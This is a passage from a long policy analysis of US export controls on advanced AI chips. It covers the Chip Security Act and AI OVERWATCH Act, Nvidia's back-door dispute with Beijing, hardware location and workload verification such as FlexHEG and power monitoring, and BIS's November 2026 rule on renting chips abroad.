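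Supporters have pointed to the text's clause on kill switches. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The clause also covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, which would include the radio in 5G CATS. On a literal reading, the Secretary would not have to require any of these but still could. Another line preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers. Congress could reassure foreign buyers more by replacing "direct" with "permit".

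### The defence bill and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Legislators often attach other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item published by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment and would press allied countries to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories.

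*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the package's provisions, including AI OVERWATCH. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that corporate profit might override national security. After reports of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) said that the three measures had gained momentum as lawmakers looked again at how China gets American chips. The article added that China denies the alleged link between the executive and Chinese intelligence services.

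Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later. According to Techkoll's Swedish news digest *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the text contains all three bills and was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow. Congress was expected to pass it within days, although some feared that linking it to a temporary spending bill could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

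The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with lawful sales. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, or until about June 2028 if it became law in December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS's January 2026 rule already excludes the B200, a Blackwell chip, from case-by-case review, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from offering Blackwell chips in a trade deal, as happened with the H200, which is one generation older.

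The version that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 also gave Congress a power of review modelled on the one it has over large arms sales. The administration would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, so the advance notice may matter more than the power to block. Under this procedure, legislators would have known about the H200 licences before they were approved, instead of months later, when Mast published the records in November.

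### Beijing's summons and Nvidia's answer

The back-door dispute became public in July 2025, when the US government was about to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 and submit documents. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that location tracking and remote shutdown were already mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

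Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that a back door or kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control and would help hackers. He rejected a comparison with phone features for finding or erasing a lost device, because the phone's owner chooses to use them. He accepted software that monitors a chip with the customer's knowledge and consent, and Nvidia later presented Fleet Intelligence as software of this kind.

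Reber also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept copies of the chips' keys so that investigators could read messages. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the field that gave investigators access, so that the government couldn't read their encrypted messages. The example is apt, but the flaw Blaze found let users escape the control rather than letting strangers read their messages. A badly designed chip mechanism might fail in the same way, inconveniencing honest buyers while smugglers got around it.

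Nvidia's complaint had some basis in the legislation in August 2025, because Cotton's bill still called for a study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. The June 2026 text dropped that item but would still have the Secretary study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use. Most of Reber's argument does not apply to the basic location check, because the chip would keep working whatever the check found.

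### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, opposed the bill on different grounds in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on the present scale unless companies have tools to detect and report it.

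The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* also cited a case announced that March, in which prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 chips worth $170 million to China. That is about $283,000 per chip, so the 600 items were probably servers containing several chips each.

Foster gave a more direct reply in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Foster gave to MIT Technology Review. According to Foster, Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the technical questions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster is a cosponsor with an interest in the answer, but his account is plausible because Nvidia had demonstrated location software in private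 by December 2025.

Foster and the association may both be right. A company can be confident that its chips will answer a timed message without knowing how well the check would hold up against a buyer who controls the server and wants to cheat. Nobody has published a test against such a buyer, so "untested" is fair, but "infeasible" is harder to defend, especially because the bill would let the Secretary rely on inspections, which BIS already conducts. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to be cautious in public, since it earns the same revenue from a chip whether or not someone later diverts it.

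Huang has since conceded part of the supporters' case. According to Techkoll, he said at a recent congressional hearing that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions.

### Reporting, licensing and disabling

The two sides often use "back door" for three different functions a chip might have: reporting its location, not running without a current licence, and shutting down on command. Location reporting poses much less risk to a customer than the other two.

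Suppose a Malaysian bank runs 10,000 chips that report their location. Its firewall has to admit messages from the landmarks, and each chip needs firmware to read them. Both give an attacker a new place to look for flaws. The chips would keep running after a failed check, although the bank might have to explain the failure to BIS. The bank can also limit how much data the chips send out. If each chip sends 20 signed replies a day of about 100 bytes each, the total is about 20 megabytes a day. Even if every byte carried stolen data, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 137 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single reply, so the bank still has to trust the firmware or have an independent party examine it.

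The record of locations may be more sensitive than the messages. A foreign government might not want the Commerce Department to hold a list of every advanced chip in its country and each chip's user, and a spy could steal that list. The June text requires the Secretary to take into account local privacy laws and laws that keep data inside a country. It also calls for recommendations on relaxing the controls for countries that accept chips with these mechanisms. If BIS relaxed the controls, buyers in Malaysia might prefer chips that report their location, because they could get more of them with less paperwork.

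Under an operating licence, as in the RAND design, the chips stop working unless the licensor renews it. An attacker could therefore harm the bank by blocking the renewals or attacking the office that issues them, without breaking into the chips. A bank with three spare monthly licences could keep its chips running for 90 days after the current one expired, which should be long enough to survive a technical fault but not a lasting political quarrel. The bank must therefore trust in the goodwill of every American administration for as long as it uses the chips, and Washington's quick reversals over the H20 in 2025 would not encourage that trust.

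This function is also the most likely next step. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to see location reporting as the start of something more intrusive.

A remote kill switch is the most dangerous option. The chip must always be able to accept a shutdown command, and anyone who stole the means of sending it might shut down thousands of machines at once. The exemption for chips in the United States would give little protection, because manufacturers generally sell the same silicon everywhere, and a switch built into exported chips would probably be in American data centres too. Even if one accepts the risk to honest customers, a kill switch is a poor choice for export control because it would do less against smuggling than an expiring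 licence. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen that never goes online would not receive the shutdown command, but its licence would still expire.

Whether this would drive buyers to other suppliers depends on their alternatives. AMD would face the same rules as Nvidia. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, few customers outside China would give up that much performance to avoid a location check. Some may still want a second supplier. On 9 December Techkoll carried a report that Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology, although nothing links that decision to the bill.

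China's behaviour is weak evidence of how other buyers would react, because a fear of back doors and a wish to help Huawei would lead to the same policy. Chinese companies bought few H20s after the summons, but Beijing has also rationed the H200, and in both cases it had a domestic chip industry to protect. Governments without a chip industry have less reason to exaggerate the risk, but they cannot easily check it. A manufacturer that can sign new firmware could later add a licence check to a chip that now only reports its location. Independent review of each update, and a right for owners to refuse it, would reassure these governments more than a promise about the current version. However, a right of refusal would also let smugglers keep the old firmware.

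## Chips that can prove how they are used

A chip can pass every location check and still do prohibited work. An H200 licensed for a civilian data centre in Shanghai could be used there to help design missiles. The licence forbids this, but BIS has little besides the owner's word about what the chip computes. Regulators of AI models have the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

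### Replaying part of a training run

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep records of the training they do. As Ansari describes the design, each chip's firmware would save the model's weights from time to time and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, the developer would give inspectors the saved weights, the program and the training data. The inspectors would check that the weights match the hashes, then rerun a stretch of training from one saved version to see whether it produces the next. The developer could not substitute a more innocent run afterwards, because its weights would not match the hashes.

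Suppose 10,000 chips train a model for 30 days and save the weights every hour, which divides the run into 720 stretches. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of them, inspectors need to rerun about 60 chosen at random, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. The reruns would take 25 days on 1,000 similar chips.

Whoever owns those 1,000 chips could copy the model. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, would avoid this. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called such a facility "a tall order".

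Because replaying a declared run does not rule out a secret one, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared work as a separate problem. One of its proposals is compute accounting, in which the owner shows that declared work used nearly all the time available on its chips. For example, if 10,000 chips can each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and declared work accounts for 95 per cent of their capacity over a month, about 5 × 10²³ operations are unaccounted for. At that rate, hiding a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 19 months. Compute accounting covers only known data centres, so states would still need to track chips or use intelligence agencies to find secret data centres.

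### The parts of a FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would do much of this checking automatically, next to the chip. The idea came from David Dalrymple, and a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA developed it in April 2025. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a small second computer that sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip.

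**The guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and everything else. It reads the instructions and data going in, the results coming out and some of the chip's memory. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved recipients can read it, and signs statements about the work. To check that the chip followed its instructions, the processor can recompute a random sample of the results. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest making the processor about as fast as one of the 192 arithmetic units on a Blackwell chip.

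They think the most promising place for an outside developer to put it is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. A data centre can replace this part without waiting for a new AI chip. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, or less with dedicated circuits.

The enclosure protects both the chip and the guarantee processor. How strong it must be depends on what the owner is guaranteeing. If the owner only makes claims about past work, the enclosure only needs to show marks of tampering that an inspector will find. If the owner promises never to exceed a limit, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder can remove the guarantee processor's controls. A battery would keep the sensors working while the chip is unplugged. The sensors and the self-destruct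 circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

Comparable products exist for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. An AI chip's enclosure would have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. A designer could seal a whole rack instead of each chip, but then nobody could repair a chip without breaking the seal. A sealed rack of 72 chips would lose one about every three years at the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate recorded at one American supercomputing centre, so a few spares could cover the losses.

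**Updates** let the parties change the rules after delivery. The guarantee processor accepts new software only if enough of a fixed list of parties have signed it. With five governments on the list and three signatures required, an attacker must steal three keys to forge an update, and any three governments can block one by refusing to sign. Requiring four signatures means an attacker must steal a fourth key, but it also lets any two governments block an urgent repair. The parties could require more signatures for a complete replacement than for a small change to a numerical limit. They could also use an update to change the list.

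If the device only issues statements, the owner can be allowed to decline an update, because each statement specifies the rules it was checked against. If the device enforces rules, the parties need a way to make owners install new ones. Petrie and Aarne would use operating licences that expire, as in offline licensing. Each licence would specify the oldest software version the chip may run. They also consider guaranteeing a minimum level of use that no update can remove. This would protect a buyer from being cut off, but the parties could not fix a flaw in the permanent part that provides the guarantee without the owner's help.

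Dalrymple's original version would have enforced internationally agreed rules entirely on the device, without reporting anything. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not do this, because many safety rules are too vague for a program to apply and trusting untested hardware that much would be unjustified without some physical inspection.

### Counting operations across a cluster

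A cap on the operations used to train a model shows how the parts would work together. No single chip knows how much work the others have done, so the guarantee processors exchange tallies:

1. Each device restarts to clear its memory, chooses a new identification number and sets its count to zero.
2. As the chip works, its guarantee processor adds the operations to that count.
3. When the device sends data to another, it attaches its log, a list of every device whose work could have influenced the data and the count for each.
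4. The receiving device adds any new entries to its own log. If it already has an entry for a device, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of the entries is the total for the result. When the total reaches the cap, the guarantee processors stop the work.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million devices would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such clusters exchange.

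Data from outside the system is a harder problem. A developer could stop at the cap, save the half-trained model and later bring it back disguised as ordinary training data, which would restart the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor approve large inputs or that the system delay them. With a cap of 10²⁶ and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs and would spend more than two years waiting between them. The system could admit small inputs freely as long as it recorded how much had entered.

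After training, the devices can combine their logs into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The statement doesn't have to reveal the exact number or anything else about the model. This is a form of workload attestation, which means proving what a chip has computed as well as which chip it is. It relies on counting the operations, which is called metering.

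### What existing chips can meter and attest

An H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links, according to Ansari. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the least secure against a dishonest owner.

Ansari compares them with two designs that need new hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on a chip, each with its own usage allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks so small could include adequate protection against attackers who deduce secret keys from power use. The second design, a FlexHEG, is easier to protect because everything sensitive is inside one enclosure, but an attacker who breaches the enclosure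 defeats the whole system. Ansari recommends adapting the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative cloud companies and using enclosed processors for international rules.

Nvidia's confidential computing is the existing product closest to attestation. Nvidia built it so that customers can rent a machine without its owner reading their data. It relies on the H100's secret key, firmware check and encryption circuits. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, have been using such features to produce signed records of training. The hardware signs a list of the software loaded at the start, then signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the declared program ran on the declared data.

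Confidential computing is optional. A developer can keep perfect records of one job and run another without any, so an auditor also needs compute accounting. Nvidia also did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip, as Tee and Happel warned when discussing location checks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is stricter, requiring accelerators to protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

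Scale was another limit. In April 2025 Nvidia's early-access version worked on a single server, while large training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia had suggested its next generation would do more. In April 2026 Ansari still listed the lack of multi-chip support as the main limitation, but based this on the 2025 FlexHEG study, so the rating may understate what newer chips can do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judged protected computing of this kind practical for smaller models but not yet for the largest.

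### Readiness and lead times

Ansari rated each of 20 mechanisms by its most advanced publicly described version and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, coarse power monitoring |
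| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registers, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires research and development | Plausible but has no working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG statements, replayable training records, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs, limits on networking built into chips |

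The methods that work now mostly depend on a cooperative cloud company or an on-site inspector. Methods that would let rival states check each other without sharing secrets are in the bottom half of the scale. The last row also includes the principle behind RAND's fixed set.

In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues assessed a narrower group of mechanisms, including verifiable training records, cluster limits, location checks and offline licensing. For each, they considered feasibility, possible attacks and open research questions. They thought officials might need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before removing existing export controls.

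Even a finished design would take years to have much effect, because developers would still have older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerators, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the largest models. If manufacturers began in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful for those models between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari uses CNAS estimates that total five and a half to eight years. Adding parts to existing servers might take two to four years if it went smoothly. The FlexHEG study aimed for deployment at scale by 2027, which no longer looks achievable.

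### Tests of power monitoring in 2026

Experiments published in 2026 tested a simpler way to check how a chip is used, by measuring its power supply from outside. Training and inference (running a finished model) draw current in different patterns because training regularly pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the weights, and inference does not.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then tried four ways of disguising training, and tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least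 99 per cent of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a test aimed at the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a successful one would make training more expensive.

In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari reported about 98 per cent accuracy from the chip's own sensors, across nine types of GPU. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner controls the software that reads those sensors and could supply false readings, which gives an outside probe an important advantage.

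*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does the work its owner has declared, and a monitor raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

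One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip raised one every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 a day. The inspector would have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as they would in a large training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) supports this approach. It reports that an external meter can detect synchronous training, in which chips update the model in step, when it is hidden within declared inference.

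Kimpson also found that an owner can defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while the inspector records the declared work, because the monitor is then set to count training as normal. In one test, training made up only 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, and the monitor then missed all hidden training of one type, with no sign that anything was wrong. The inspector would therefore need to control the chip during the recording. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million weights, and neither study tested a chip in a large cluster.

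These experiments tested sensors, not a complete FlexHEG with a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around both built-in and external devices until much more research was done, and the 2026 results do not refute that expectation.

### Certifying a chip for two rivals

Before granting an export licence, the US government has to be satisfied that a chip's owner can't use it in forbidden ways. An agreement between the United States and China would require more, because each government would rely on evidence from chips in the other's data centres. The US would fear that China had altered its chips to hide forbidden work, while China would fear that an American design could leak secrets or be shut down remotely, a suspicion it raised with Nvidia in 2025.

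*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the FlexHEG study, proposes an international body to oversee certification. Experts from both sides would first review the design and ask the reason for every choice. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, which shows why reading a finished design may not reassure a suspicious government. They expect software and circuits to be easier to check than enclosures, so they suggest that the two sides design a new enclosure together.

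They also want the specifications to be public so that independent researchers can look for flaws. Makers of secure hardware often keep their physical defences secret to make attacks harder, but secrecy would help little here because the most likely attackers are the governments in the agreement, which would know the design anyway.

If the two governments could not agree on one processor, each could supply its own, and the device would stop whenever the processors' outputs differed. Neither government could then falsify a statement alone, but either could disable the device by making its own processor produce a different output.

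Certification would continue in the factory. Representatives of each side would watch production, and a separate organisation would test the guarantee processors. The body would assign devices to customers at random, so that nobody could direct a compromised batch to a particular buyer. It would also take about one device in 1,000 for extensive tests, including detailed imaging of the circuits. The chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices this way is:

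P = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is less than 10 per cent for 100 compromised devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. Sampling therefore works better against hiding a huge training run than against stealing a model, which might require only one compromised device.

After delivery, the body would keep a register and inspect randomly chosen devices for tampering. It would also have to count ordinary AI chips and watch the factories that make them, since a country could otherwise build a secret cluster from chips without a guarantee processor. The agreement would therefore have to cover Huawei's production as well as Nvidia's. Petrie and colleagues say that the lack of a tamper-protection standard suited to AI chips is an obstacle.

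Governments could use certified chips only to verify each other's statements, or they could also have the chips enforce a shared limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues favour enforcement, with caps that would stop any training run above an agreed size. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready, if governments are willing to admit inspectors.

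Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to study when states would keep such an agreement. They found it stable if early detection limited a cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent, the race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory was not worth much more than the existing balance of power. If a state values that balance at 1, victory at 1.5 and either defeat or catastrophe at 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than the 1 it gets by complying. A government that thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible would have a stronger reason to cheat, however well the chips worked.

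### Objections and the designers' replies

The most immediate objection is that chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Designers reply that a data centre could fit one in its network equipment or install external sensors. Both options need the owner's cooperation, and a buyer of smuggled chips has no more reason to cooperate with them than to install Petrie's firmware update.

Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers improve models by having them do more work after training. The tally of operations avoids this problem by counting both, but it also counts harmless work. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 linked chips would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 289 days even if they only answered customers' queries. The operator would then have to restart the chips and reload a certified model, or the rule would need an exemption that a cheater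 might exploit.

Counting a chip's calculations cannot show what its owner intends. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for weaknesses in software. It does the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the weaknesses or use them to break in. BIS's ban on military use of licensed H200s has the same problem, because a simulation of air flowing over a missile may look much like one for a civilian aircraft. A FlexHEG could enforce a limit on the size of a training run far more reliably than a ban on a type of customer.

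The guarantee processor raises privacy concerns because it would see a company's most valuable data. The designers answer that it would analyse the data on the spot and release only a short signed conclusion, and that outsiders could inspect its published design. A device set up only for verification would not give governments any new power to stop work. Petrie and colleagues still acknowledge that a worldwide system could be abused, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards do not remove the incentive for spies to attack a component that all of a laboratory's data passes through.

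A state that owns the chips could also attack the hardware in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. Ansari replies that opening and altering thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture the greater danger, since it would affect every chip in a production run, and therefore proposes a standard that tampering should leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. That standard is reasonable for a cap on large training runs if inspectors are allowed to examine the chips, because a cheater would have to alter many of them to break the cap.

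## Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check and stay with its lawful owner while a company in Shenzhen uses it over a network. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, and some of China's largest technology companies were renting thousands of American chips abroad. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement does not cover data centres in the United States.

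### Why renting was not an export

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud customer sends a program and data to a machine and gets results back. The machine never crosses a border, so in BIS's view nobody had exported it. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on American servers, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

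Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model. The chips need fast links only to each other, and they are all in one place, so the developer can be anywhere. Downloading a finished one-terabyte model at 1 GB/s takes about 17 minutes.

Renting gives the customer less control than buying. The chips' owner can cut off access and usually knows which account used which machines. A weapons laboratory would also hesitate to put its secrets on a foreign company's computers. But nobody can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded.

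The November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad covered buying chips but not renting them. In the regulation, BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country. Under the rule, Alibaba needed a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but not to rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, collected several examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had also sought restricted American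 technology through cloud services in third countries.

The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, on about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 B200 chips in total. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance also planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell them in China.

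The B200 exceeds both limits that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review of sales to China. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent better chips than they had a realistic chance of buying.

### The guidance of May 2026

For about a year, some Chinese companies may have been able to buy chips abroad instead of renting them, because exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried companies such as Alibaba could have legally bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries outside China.

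BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied. Other officials also denied there had been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Tech Times puts the gap at 18 months, but the announcement that caused the confusion came only a little over 12 months before the confirmation.

The officials who denied that there was a gap in the license requirement have the better legal argument. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that BIS only moved the requirement from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6. In January 2026 BIS also kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which would have made little sense if those companies could buy chips without applying for a license.

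An exporter could still easily have read the 2025 announcement as permission. BIS seems to have recognised this, because its guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had, "until further notice". Hogan Lovells notes that this includes data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the number of such chips was unclear.

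The guidance concerned buyers. A Chinese company could still rent as many chips as it liked from someone else.

### What the November rule requires

BIS released its rule on renting chips abroad in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

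*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" because an executive order now tells agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they mean artificial intelligence. The term covers the same chips as before, which Morrison Foerster lists as everything in 3A090 except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, everything in 4A090, and the related ".z" items. The H20 is in none of these entries, so a data centre can still rent out any number of H20s.

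The new section 744.24 requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS will review applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to rent chips in Malaysia therefore faces an easier test than one that wants to own them there, because BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for chips the company would own.

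The licence is for moving the chips, and the customer matters because it determines how they will be used. Some news reports say that BIS now treats remote access itself as an export, which is not quite right. BIS can also apply the rule after delivery, because the EAR already count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. If a data centre in Johor begins with local customers and later rents 5,000 H100s to Tencent, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

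Morrison Foerster adds that the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content does not apply, so a foreign company cannot avoid the rule by building a few controlled chips into a much larger machine.

Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers all five to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports.

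The two requirements are separate, and a seller has to check both:

| Destination of the chips | Chinese use | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | None | No | Yes, because of the country |
| American company in Malaysia | None | No | No, with monthly reports |
| American company in Malaysia | Alibaba rents 1,000 H100s | No | Yes, because of the customer |
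| Japanese company in Japan | Tencent rents 1,000 H100s | No | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company in Japan | Tencent rents 500 H100s | No | No |
| ByteDance subsidiary in Japan | Owns the chips | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Ohio | ByteDance rents 10,000 H100s | No | No |

A data centre that was already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it keeps renting above the threshold without one, it may "face future export restrictions". This would worry a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but not an owner who has no plans to buy more. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, if they meet certain conditions.

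Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were legal. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object and can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027.

The licence requirement for Chinese customers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos.

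When BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Without that reach, BIS might have had no jurisdiction over a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan.

### The threshold in chips

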